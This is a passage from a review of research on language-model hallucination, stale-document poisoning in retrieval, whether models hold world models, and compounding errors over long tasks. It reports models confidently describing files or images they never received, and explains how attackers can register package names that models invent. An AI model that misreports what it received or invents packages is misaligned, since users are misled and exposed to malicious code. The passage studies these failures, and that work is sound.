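The last row is part of the row above it. Packages are bundles of code that programmers install from public registries, and one request named a JavaScript package, "dotenv-vault-lite", that does not exist. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, still gave an installation command, several usage examples and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models failed on that request. The mistake can be dangerous because an attacker can register the invented name and publish malicious code under it.

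Larger models probably do better on theoretical impossibilities because textbooks and lecture notes explain those results repeatedly. Hardly anyone writes down that a particular package does not exist. To be sure that it doesn't, a model would need a nearly complete list of real packages, which changes daily. It could still treat an unfamiliar name as a reason for caution, but names like "express-fastrouter" are made of familiar parts. Anthropic's researchers traced a similar failure in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a half-familiar name switched off the default refusal. Across all 17 models, misspelled names of real packages led to hallucinations on 14% of requests, compared with 94% for correctly spelled names of fictional JavaScript packages.

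The closest comparison of size alone is between two OpenAI models, gpt-oss 20B and gpt-oss 120B, which belong to the same family and had similar training. Both hallucinated on 46% of the requests. The larger model hallucinated slightly less often on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%) and about as often on nonexistent software (80% against 79%). However, the smaller model uses only about 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token, and the larger about 5.1 billion. The comparison is therefore a fair test of whether more total parameters help, but a weak test of whether more computation does.

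Models of about the same size can differ far more than that. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, hallucinated on 29% of the requests, while a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion did so on 68%. Gemma also beat DeepSeek-V3.2, which is more than twenty times larger and hallucinated on 53%. The differences must come largely from data, design and post-training. Newer models did not always do better either. Qwen3-Coder 30B hallucinated on 56% of the requests, compared with 37% for the older Qwen2.5-Coder 32B.

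Training a model to reason before it answers does not reliably solve the problem either. The DeepSeek-R1 version, a reasoning model, did much worse than Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, which is not one. MiniMax-M3, another reasoning model, had the lowest overall hallucination rate at 23%, and its rate for JavaScript and Rust packages was 50%, far below those of the other large models. But on 28 of 361 requests it reached its token limit while still reasoning and gave no answer. When Dasu and colleagues gave it eight times as many tokens, 23 of those 28 attempts finished.

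Dasu and colleagues also gave the models 91 similar requests that could be satisfied, and only one of the 1,547 responses was a refusal, so the models could have been more careful. Hallucination rates also varied with small changes in wording. Models hallucinated on 43% of the impossible requests that began with "I'm learning" a language, but on 64% of those presented as examples for internal documentation. Each request appeared with only one wording, so some of that gap may reflect differences between the requests themselves.

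The study does not include the leading closed models of late 2026, which may do better. Its requests are also designed to make models invent things, so the overall rate of 54% does not estimate how often coding assistants do so in ordinary work. The rate was 5% on the requests that could be satisfied.

For models of any size, checking every package name against a registry would take little effort and catch most of these inventions, but not all. In 18% of the hallucinations about nonexistent software, the model wrote ordinary working code and falsely attached the fictional name to it. An invented name can also match a real but unrelated package. MiniMax-M2.7 recommended "pywfm" for reading oscilloscope files, but the real package of that name is for a kind of machine learning.

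### Searching for the answer

A registry check is a simple case of retrieval. AA-Omniscience does not allow retrieval, so it tests models in a harder situation than many users face. In principle, web search should help most with rare facts, where training helps least.

The HalluHard benchmark measures hallucination in conversations of several turns. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, medical guidelines, research and programming, and it requires models to cite sources for their claims. The best system in the original tests in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated at a rate of about 30%, roughly half its rate without search. Search did more to prevent invented sources than to ensure that real sources supported the claims. Long conversations add another difficulty because an early mistake stays in the text that the model reads before each new reply.

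Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, so the 30% figure comes from a model a year older than the best current ones. It still shows that models need judgment even with retrieval. They have to search for the right thing, read the result correctly and notice when it does not answer the question.

Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, points out that a file upload can fail without warning and the model may describe the contents anyway. OpenAI tested for a similar fault by deleting the images from a set of questions about images. The o3 model answered 86.7% of the questions as if it had seen the images. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. That is a big improvement in four months, and extra knowledge could not have fixed the fault, because a model cannot know what a missing image shows.

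A retrieved document can also be out of date. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had changed in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. One legal example is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, which for four decades had required judges to defer to federal agencies on unclear laws. An assistant that retrieved an older legal guide would find *Chevron* described as current law.

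The September 2026 study first asked each question without a document. If the model answered correctly, the study asked again and supplied a genuine but outdated source. It counted a failure only when the model went from right to wrong, so retrieval had caused every failure. Adding one outdated document turned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers (89%) into wrong ones.

The prompt's instructions strongly affect how often a model changes a correct answer after reading an outdated document. When Ahmed and colleagues supplied an outdated medical document without telling the model to trust it, a Llama model changed 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model 37%. When the prompt told them to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. Larger models were not systematically more resistant, and results varied by subject. Under the same instruction, the failure rate was between 17%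 and 35% for software questions but reached 91% in medicine for the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

A model that follows a document as instructed is arguably working correctly. Faithfulness tests reward this behaviour, and models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials. Training a model to stick to its sources can therefore make it less accurate when those sources are wrong.

The experiment is harsher than most real searches, which return several documents, often including a recent one. The 89% is the chance that a stale document harms the answer when it is the only evidence supplied. It does not measure how often a stale document is the only evidence.

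To find the cause, Ahmed and colleagues then took 50 of the cases and changed only the date on which the question was supposedly asked, so that the same old document was valid in one version and outdated in the other. The models mostly gave the same answer both times. When the prompt also stated when the old advice had stopped applying, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama switched in 47 or 50, depending on the format. The larger models could apply an explicit end date, but they rarely treated the advice as outdated based on the question's date alone.

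This is partly a problem for the software that selects documents. Ahmed and colleagues tried ranking documents partly by how recent they were and whether anything had replaced them. This reduced the failures by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were reliable, but most of the problem remained. A medical or legal product would do better to track which guidance is in force, as legal database publishers already do for court decisions.

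### Why court cases are a poor measure

Lawyers are submitting more fake references, even if models invent fewer than they used to. Voss reports that a public tracker listed 1,598 US court cases involving citations made up by AI by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one, the court imposed sanctions of more than $110,000 on attorneys who had cited 15 nonexistent cases.

The number of briefs that cite fake cases depends on how many lawyers use AI as well as on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 briefs written with AI in one year, and 2% of them, or 200, cite a fake case. If they file 200,000 the next year and the share drops to 0.5%, there are 1,000. The number of bad briefs has risen fivefold even though the share has fallen by three quarters.

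Other things affect the count too. Judges and opposing lawyers find more fake citations now that they know to look for them. Some lawyers use older or free models that are worse than the best ones available. A fake case also reaches the court only if nobody checks it first. In June 2026 Masnick, writing on the website Techdirt, described lawyers for an American campaign group who were caught citing fake cases and then filed a corrected brief that cited more. A lawyer with access to a legal database could have found the second set of errors in minutes.

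Scientific papers show a similar rise. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations were invented in 2025 alone. The increase followed the spread of language models and was largest in fields that adopted them quickly. Those figures work out to about one invented citation in 750 references, which understates the 2025 rate because the audit also covers earlier years. The rate among AI-written references is probably higher still, since many of the papers contain none and authors will have removed some fakes before submitting.

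These counts are good evidence of harm, and they show that courts and journals cannot rely on users to check a model's output. But they don't measure whether the models are improving. To measure that, researchers would have to put the same legal questions to successive models and look up every case in the answers, as Queen and Zou did with the literature reviews of 2023.

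## Whether language models contain world models

Sceptics also argue that learning to predict text does not give a network a reliable model of the world, an objection that reducing hallucinations would not answer. Researchers have studied this mostly with board games, street maps and simple physics, where they know the true state at every moment and can compare it with the network's predictions and internal activity.

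### What counts as a world model

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that researchers use the term "world model" for video generators, learned simulators and even systems that only choose actions. Zhu's definition covers any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Almost every useful network would meet this definition, so it can't settle whether language models contain world models in any more demanding sense.

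Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give a stricter definition. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network turns camera images into motor commands. The network contains a world model if some simple function can turn its internal activations into the robot's position on a floor plan. In symbols:

g(f₁(α(w))) ≈ φ(w)

Here w is the state of the real room, α is the camera that turns the room into an image, f₁ is the first part of the network, and φ(w) is the robot's true position on the plan. The function g, in practice a probe, reads the activations. It has to be simple, because a complicated g could itself compute the position from any activations that preserved the image.

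The definition is about what happens inside the network, so accurate behaviour is not enough to meet it. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table, but few people would say it had a model of the game.

A successful probe is not enough either. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add conditions that rule out trivial cases:

- **Learned:** an equally simple function could not read the same information from the input. Statistics on which words occur together already contain a rough map of the world, so finding the locations of cities in a network's activations doesn't show that the network worked them out.
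- **Emergent:** the information is not simply the answer that the training demanded. A network trained to label reviews as positive or negative will obviously represent sentiment.
- **Causal:** the network uses the information. A large network has so many activations that a probe may find something in them that never affects the output.

Testing the last condition requires an intervention, in which researchers change the representation and check whether the output changes to match. In 2017, for example, researchers found that a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews had a single neuron that tracked the writer's mood. The network wrote negative reviews when they held the neuron at one value and positive reviews when they held it at another.

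This definition covers only the current state of a domain. A system that plans also needs to represent how actions change that state, and the three researchers leave this to future work. They also expect a general-purpose system to have at most "local" world models, which operate for only some kinds of input.

For Gary Marcus, a world model must be persistent, stable and updatable. An ordinary chess program has one, because it stores the position of every piece and changes that record only after a move. Marcus points out that language models can recite the rules of chess and still make illegal moves. He argues that they would not do this if they kept a proper record of the board and applied the rules to it. Similarly, he thinks they invent biographical details because they have no stable record of the person to consult and produce likely text instead.

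A network that makes an illegal move did not correctly apply the rules to an accurate representation of the board at that moment. It may still have had a representation, which might have been accurate for the first thirty moves, or which the network might have failed to use. A network with an approximate, local model would meet Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model but fail Marcus's test. Some of the disagreement about whether language models have world models is therefore about what the term means.

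### The Othello experiment

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of moves does not directly show what the board looks like.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The network saw only sequences of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and was not told the rules or that there was a board. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it had not just memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without the games that began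 with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games. That copy's top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time.

The team then trained probes to read the colour of each square from the activations. The best probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares, while similar probes on an untrained network were wrong on about 26%.

In the most important part of the experiment, the team altered the activations until the probe's output showed a board with one disc changed, let the network finish its computation, and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out, compared with 2.68 without the alteration. The intervention worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce, so the network can't have been recalling positions from its training.

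Later work corrected one of the paper's conclusions. Simple linear probes had been wrong on more than 20% of squares, which suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the network records each disc as belonging to the current player or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. With those labels, a linear probe read over 99% of squares correctly, and the researchers could change a disc in the network's representation of the board by adding a single vector to the activations. A failed probe is therefore only weak evidence that a world model is missing, because the researcher may have guessed the wrong format.

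Nanda and colleagues also found that the network's internal board does not explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in a game most of the empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. But altering the internal board still changed the network's late moves as expected. Othello-GPT seems to use both a world model and a set of shortcuts.

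### What a capable agent has to know

Othello-GPT shows that a network trained only to predict the next token can learn a world model. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens and colleagues proved that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Their proof shows how to recover an approximate copy of that model just by giving the agent goals and watching what it chooses.

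An agent's choices can reveal its predictions. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door 70% of the time. We ask the agent to choose between two goals for its next ten pulls, that the door opens more than k times or that it opens at most k times. An agent that is good at reaching its goals will pick the more likely one, which is "more than k" when k is 6 or lower and "at most k" when k is 7 or higher. The point where it switches shows that it treats the probability as roughly 70%, even if it has never stated a number. More pulls would give a more precise figure.

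The original theorem assumes that the agent performs almost as well as possible, always makes the same choice in the same situation, and can see the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the last two assumptions and proves that an agent must contain a model of its environment even if it acts partly at random or sees only part of that environment. It also extends the result to somewhat less general agents.

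This weakens the idea that a highly capable agent could be only a mimic. But the theorem does not show that today's language models are general enough for it to apply, or that further training will make them so. Its notion of a world model is also looser than that of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg. Recovering the lever's probability took a series of carefully chosen questions, and the theorem would still hold if the knowledge were spread through the network in a form that no simple probe could read.

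LeCun could cite the result to support his view that AI needs world models. His opponents can reply that if a language model becomes a reliable agent across many long tasks, it will have acquired a world model, whether or not anyone designed one for it.

### Predicting the next state of a text environment

Li, Wang and colleagues (December 2025) tested whether language models can predict the results of actions. They asked the models to play the part of text-based environments, where an agent types a command, such as to open a drawer, and receives a description of what happened.

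They compared leading models that had only instructions, or instructions and three examples, with small models that they trained on tens of thousands of recorded sessions. The percentages in this table are exact matches with the real environment's reply:

| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B after training | Consistency ratio of the trained model |
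|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 65% | 77% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science tasks) | 57% | 73% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 18% | 49% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 59% | 57% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench (software tools) | 0% | 0% | 48.9% | not measured |

To calculate the consistency ratio, the team had an agent carry out a task inside the trained model's simulation, then repeated the same actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of the repeated actions by the agent's normal success rate. A ratio near 1 means that plans made in the simulation also work in the real environment.

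The trained model did very well in environments with fixed rules, and it handled rooms and layouts that were not in its training data. In the shopping environment, it had to invent search results, and its simulation drifted from the real shop. When the team supplied real search results at the start, the ratio for one agent, GPT-4o, rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

The low scores of the leading models are harder to interpret. GPT-5 matched the real reply in ALFWorld 35% of the time without examples and 67% with three. Three examples can't teach a model much about kitchens, so much of the improvement probably came from learning how to phrase the reply.

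An imperfect simulator can still be useful. In WebShop, where an agent can't undo a purchase, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 18% to 33% when it could check the likely outcome in the simulation up to twice before buying. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved less, from 61% to 65% at most.

The study shows that training a language model to predict text can produce a good simulator of a simple environment, even with only 7 billion parameters. But the researchers had to train it on that kind of environment, and in ALFWorld and SciWorld they gave it a full description of the starting state. They also measured only its predictions, so the study doesn't show what representation produced them. As training data increased, accuracy levelled off after about 20,000 sessions in the environments with fixed rules, but it was still rising at 160,000 examples on the software tools.

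### A map that does not fit together

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known negative result. It argues that a network can nearly always predict a legal next step and still have a very poor model of its domain. The paper's test comes from automata theory. A deterministic finite automaton is a finite set of states, with fixed rules for which moves each state allows and where each move leads. In a street map, for example, the intersections are states and the turns are moves.

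Imagine a town where two streets run east-west, with Second Street north of First Street. Four avenues, named A to D from west to east, connect them. Every road is two-way.

A driver at First and A can go east and then north, or north and then east. Both routes end at Second and B, so any directions possible after one route must be possible after the other. If a network allows a further turn west after one route but not after the other, it is treating one intersection as two places, which the paper calls a failure of compression.

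A driver at First and B and a driver at First and C can both go north, east or west, so their next move alone can't show which intersection they are at. But the driver at C can go two blocks west, while the driver at B can go only one. The network has to recognise this difference, which the paper calls distinction. The Myhill-Nerode theorem guarantees that for any two different states in a minimal automaton, some sequence of moves is allowed from only one of them. That sequence may be long, so a test of single moves can miss serious mistakes.

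Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained networks from scratch on directions between intersections in Manhattan, starting from real records of taxi rides. One network learned from shortest routes and another from random walks around the city. The team also tested what happened when they forced the networks to take detours, by replacing some of their turns with other legal turns:

| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
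|---|---|---|
| Preferred next turn is legal | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Compression score | 10% | 50% |
| Distinguishing sequences recognised | 20% | 100% |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% chance of a detour at each turn | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 74% |

The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest possible route 97% of the time in normal conditions, but a few unexpected turns made it almost useless. Its probe score would not have revealed this weakness, which supports the view that a successful probe proves little about whether a network contains a world model.

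The team also tried to draw the map that the networks' directions implied. Even the network trained on random walks produced a map with streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. To test whether random mistakes could explain this, the team added them to correct directions at the same rate as the network's errors. The resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so the network's errors were not just random.

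The compression test is strict. The team sampled 30 continuations after one route, and the network failed if, after the other route, it gave any turn in those continuations a probability below 1%. A score of 50% therefore doesn't mean half of the network's directions were wrong. The detours are better evidence of a practical problem.

Both networks learned by predicting the next token, so the difference between them matters for the wider argument. Vafa, Chen and colleagues found an even larger difference between two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games scored 98% for compression and almost always made legal moves after detours. The version trained on championship games scored 0% for compression, and with a 10% chance of a detour at each move it completed only 5% of games legally. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), which uses both kinds of games,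 presents the Othello work as support for the view that language models learn the rules of a system. The automaton test suggests that whether they do depends heavily on which games they are trained on.

Good players avoid bad moves, so their games contain neither illegal moves nor terrible ones, and a network trained on them gets little evidence for telling the two apart. Random games show everything the rules allow. Most human writing is probably closer to the championship games, because people seldom write down every possibility in a situation. This suggests that a model trained on text will have gaps in what it learns, but also that more varied data could fill some of them.

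A different training objective may help too. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained networks to predict several future tokens at once. This gave the networks more similar representations of different routes to the same place, but it could also teach them shortcuts that do not exist. In a small example with the paths A→C→E and B→D→E, the network strengthened a link from A to D, which had never occurred in its data. To counter this, the team added a penalty that keeps each prediction close to the network's later internal state. They report that the networks then produced more legal routes and resisted disruption better, including on the Manhattan task.

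### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler accurately described the planets' orbits in the seventeenth century. Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that could predict orbits as Kepler did had also learned anything like Newton's law.

They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then gave it a small amount of additional training to predict the force on a planet. A network that already represented masses and distances should learn this quickly, because the force follows from them:

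F = G m₁m₂/r²

The predictions were poor. The team used a program to search for the formula that best fitted them, and repeated the search on five sets of solar systems. Each search found a different formula, and none made physical sense. One made the force depend on the cosine of a cosine of one of the masses. The team also ran the search on predictions from a very simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities. It found Newton's law in all five sets, so the search program did not cause the failure.

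One objection is that a planet is so much lighter than its sun that its mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so a network given only positions cannot work out that mass. To partly address this, the team gave the network two correct force values from each system in the test, which left distance as the only quantity that varied within a system. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses. The formulas were still wrong.

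The study also looked again at Othello. A network trained to report the whole board often got some discs wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The network had apparently learned as much of the board as its original task required. That knowledge was still useful for a new task. After a little training to judge which colour had more discs, one pretrained network was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a version without pretraining on Othello.

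Both networks seem to have learned only what their training task rewarded. Training on position data rewarded predicting orbits accurately, but not learning a concept of force.

### Chess against an opponent who wants illegal moves

Marcus's examples of illegal moves come from ordinary use, so they don't show how common such moves are or what causes them. Balogh and Jelasity ran a controlled test in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (February 2026). They trained 24 small networks, using six collections of chess games and four training methods. The networks trained on the largest collections chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on normal test games.

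The researchers then had each network play against an opponent that made only legal moves. At every turn, the opponent looked for the move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. All 24 networks failed the test, which required them never to make an illegal move. Against the networks trained on 10 million random games, the opponent provoked an illegal move in at least 97% of games.

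A network trained on 16 million games between people did much better at first, with the opponent provoking an illegal move in about 38% of games. But those games began with openings from the training data. When games began with random legal openings instead, the figure rose to 67% after ten random moves by each player and 86% after thirty. The network had seemed reliable partly because it kept the game in familiar positions. Many of the networks also became unreliable once a game went beyond 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. The rules of chess don't change at that point, so a network that relied on the board alone should not have been affected.

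Training on more data helped, but the basic network still often broke the rules. Against an opponent who chose legal moves at random, it made an illegal move in 95% of games when trained on 500,000 random games and in 67% when trained on 10 million.

Balogh and Jelasity also trained probes to read the board, and these were often right when the network was wrong. When they chose moves to confuse the probe, only 2% to 19% of the illegal replies from the networks with the most training data would have been legal on the board as the probe read it. They conclude that most of the networks do not use the board that the probes find.

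That conclusion is slightly too strong. The probes read the network's last layer, and the network may have used its representation of the board to choose a move before that point. The successful interventions on Othello-GPT began in the middle layers. A similar experiment on these chess networks might find a representation of the board that does affect their moves.

### How much this says about large models

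Most of the negative results come from networks that are small by current standards and were trained on only one task. The chess networks had 86 million parameters, and the largest taxi network had 1.5 billion. None of them could write out a board position and check a move against it, as a reasoning model can. Large language models are also trained on explanations of chess, maps and gravity, so they don't have to infer the rules from sequences of moves alone.

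But in some ways the small networks' task was easier. All their capacity was available for one domain, and they were trained on millions of error-free examples. If a network can't learn a consistent map of Manhattan under those conditions, it is hard to assume that a larger one will learn a consistent model of medicine from books and websites. The larger model does have more varied data, and variety made a great difference in both the taxi and Othello experiments.

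The automaton and orbit studies included small tests of large language models. Vafa, Chen and colleagues gave eight models, including GPT-4, puzzles about the seating of three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. They then gave the models two sets of clues that allowed the same seating arrangements, and asked whether further statements could be true. GPT-4 answered consistently in only 21% of cases. According to the paper's text, no model scored above 40%, but its table lists 53% for Qwen 1.5 110B. This test is also strict, because a model failed a case if even one of its five answers was inconsistent. If the five answers were independent, a score of 21% would mean that GPT-4 was consistent about 73% of the time on each statement. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

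The orbit study tested three reasoning models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's position at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, though, and the prompt called the numbers "outcomes" without mentioning force, so a model could know Newton's law and not realise that it applied. That would still be a failure for someone who needs the right answer, but a different one from having no model of gravity.

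In more recent tests in HalluWorld's simulated rooms, GPT-5.5 was much better at tracking what it could see than at predicting changes. But the benchmark checks only answers, so it doesn't show whether the model had one coherent picture of the room or a collection of rules that usually agreed.

A collection of rules is enough for some purposes. The taxi network trained on shortest routes would serve most passengers well in a city where no street ever closed, and an astronomer who only wants to know where Mars will be next month can use Kepler's laws. Problems arise when conditions change in a way that the training data did not cover. The glass-door version of the Monty Hall puzzle affected earlier language models much as detours affected the taxi network, because it kept the familiar wording but changed the one fact that mattered.

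These experiments support a cautious version of the sceptics' second premise, that learning to predict text does not reliably produce a correct world model. They contradict the stronger claim that it never can, since Othello-GPT learned a model of the board and used it. The question is still open for the largest current models, partly because access to them is limited. Outsiders can test a closed model with detours and altered puzzles, but only the company that owns it can change its activations, as researchers did in the experiment that made the Othello-GPT result convincing.

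## Whether small errors add up over long tasks

Even a network with a good internal model of its subject makes some mistakes, and LeCun argues that these mistakes doom long answers, because each token builds on the ones before it. If every token has a probability e of sending the answer irretrievably wrong, an answer of n tokens is right with probability:

P(right) = (1 − e)^n

The formula works the same way for the steps of a task. With a 1% error rate, the chance of success is 37% after 100 steps and almost nothing after 1,000:

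| Error rate per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The table also offers some hope, since cutting the error rate to a tenth lets a system go ten times as far with the same chance of success. The argument depends on four premises:

- The error rate is the same at every step.
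- A mistake at one step does not change the chance of a mistake at another.
- The system never recovers from a mistake.
- Only one sequence of steps leads to a right answer.

The last premise is false for tokens, because a question can have thousands of correct answers in different words. The error rate also varies from token to token, since grammar or context almost determines many of them. If only one token in 50 carries a real risk of error, a 1,000-token answer has 20 such tokens, and a 1% error rate at each gives an 82% chance that the whole answer is correct.

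Recovering from errors changes the result even more. Suppose a system that is on track has a 1% chance of going off track at each step, and once off track has a 20% chance of getting back. In the long run it is on track about 95% of the time (0.20/0.21), whether the task has a thousand steps or a million. A reasoning model can recover this way by correcting a wrong intermediate step before it answers.

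The premises are more plausible for an agent's actions, because one deleted file can ruin a project. They are also plausible for the learned world models LeCun prefers, because a system that uses one to plan many steps ahead also feeds each prediction into the next. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), lists compounding prediction errors among the persistent challenges for these models.

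### The Apple puzzles

"The Illusion of Thinking", a paper published by Apple researchers in June 2025, tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that could be made longer or shorter. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked each one.

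According to *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), the models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero with more. Apple's team also found that the models wrote less reasoning once the puzzles became too hard, and that giving them the solution algorithm barely helped. Sceptics took the collapse as evidence that the models did not really reason.

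Compounding errors alone could cause much of this collapse. With an error rate of 0.5% per move, a model would solve the puzzle 86% of the time with five disks, 28% with eight and less than 1% with ten. The drop looks sudden because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. But compounding doesn't explain why the models reasoned less on harder puzzles.

The reply "The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking", which listed Claude Opus as an author alongside Alex Lawsen, argued that the models had reached their token limit. This must be true of the longest puzzles, because at about ten tokens per move, 15 disks would take over 300,000 tokens and Apple's limit was 64,000. But eight disks would take only about 2,500 tokens, which is well within that limit.

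The reply also pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, but Apple still scored the models as having failed these puzzles.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro and split the Tower of Hanoi into smaller subproblems, so that the model did not have to write the whole solution at once. The model still struggled at around eight disks, so output limits cannot fully explain the failures. It solved River Crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs once the researchers left out the impossible ones.

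The Hanoi result therefore shows a real weakness in the models of early 2025, which often went wrong partway through a long procedure when they carried it out alone. The River Crossing result mainly shows that the test was faulty.

### What voting can fix

One way to reduce errors is to attempt each step three times and take the majority answer. If each attempt is either right or wrong in the same way, the majority is wrong only when at least two attempts fail:

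3e²(1 − e) + e³

With e = 0.01, this is about 0.03%, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from 0.004% to about 74%. Five attempts per step would raise it to 99%.

Voting works only if the attempts fail independently. Suppose that one step in 1,000 is so misleading that the model gets it wrong every time, and that random slips account for the rest of the 1% error rate. With three attempts per step, voting removes most of the slips, but the chance of completing 1,000 steps is only about 29%. More attempts can't raise it above 37%, because voting doesn't help on a step that the model always gets wrong.

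### A million moves without an error

In November 2025 Meyerson and colleagues used voting to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, made no errors. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that, unlike the models that had failed Apple's test, does not reason at length.

MAKER asked for one move at a time. Each call to the model supplied the positions of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting positions. The system kept sampling answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If p is the chance that a single answer is right, k the required lead and s the number of steps, and the wrong answers all agree with each other (the worst case), then:

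P(no errors) = [1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k]^(−s)

With p = 0.99, a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of completing all the moves, and a lead of four gives 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a few more votes per step. GPT-4.1 mini made roughly one error per thousand short replies, so a lead of three was enough.

Shared errors still appeared. A few steps had much higher error rates than the rest for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The team discarded replies longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because both were signs of confused reasoning. When they accepted long replies and repaired the formatting, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than chance would predict.

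The researchers also gave the system a lot of help. They wrote the solution strategy into every prompt, decided what counted as a step and chose a puzzle in which each step has one correct answer, so software could count matching replies. They acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle. They wanted to test whether a language model could carry out a known plan, not whether it could think of one.

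MAKER shows that a fixed error rate does not have to ruin a long task. It is much weaker evidence about work such as preparing a legal case, where nobody can list the steps in advance and two good drafts will never match word for word. Using larger steps would not solve this. According to Meyerson and colleagues, the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of steps in each call, because long answers rarely agree exactly. They report promising early results from a version that divides up the task on its own, but they tested it only on multiplying large numbers.

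### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

MAKER also kept the model from seeing its earlier replies. *LEAD* (2026), which tests models on the Tower of Hanoi and a checker-jumping puzzle, notes that discarding the history this way prevents errors from building up through the context. A chatbot or agent normally keeps that history.

In a September 2025 study, "The Illusion of Diminishing Returns", Akshit Sinha and colleagues measured how the history of a task affects models' accuracy. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn they named some of the words, and the model had to look up the numbers and update a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, yet accuracy per turn fell as the task went on.

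To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer wrong answers. Models made more mistakes when the record contained more mistakes. Larger models had this problem too, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it. With reasoning, GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

For models without reasoning, these results contradict the formula's first two premises in a way that makes long tasks harder than it predicts. But the study also emphasised how much small gains in accuracy help. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% extends the task length at which a system succeeds half the time from 69 steps to 693.

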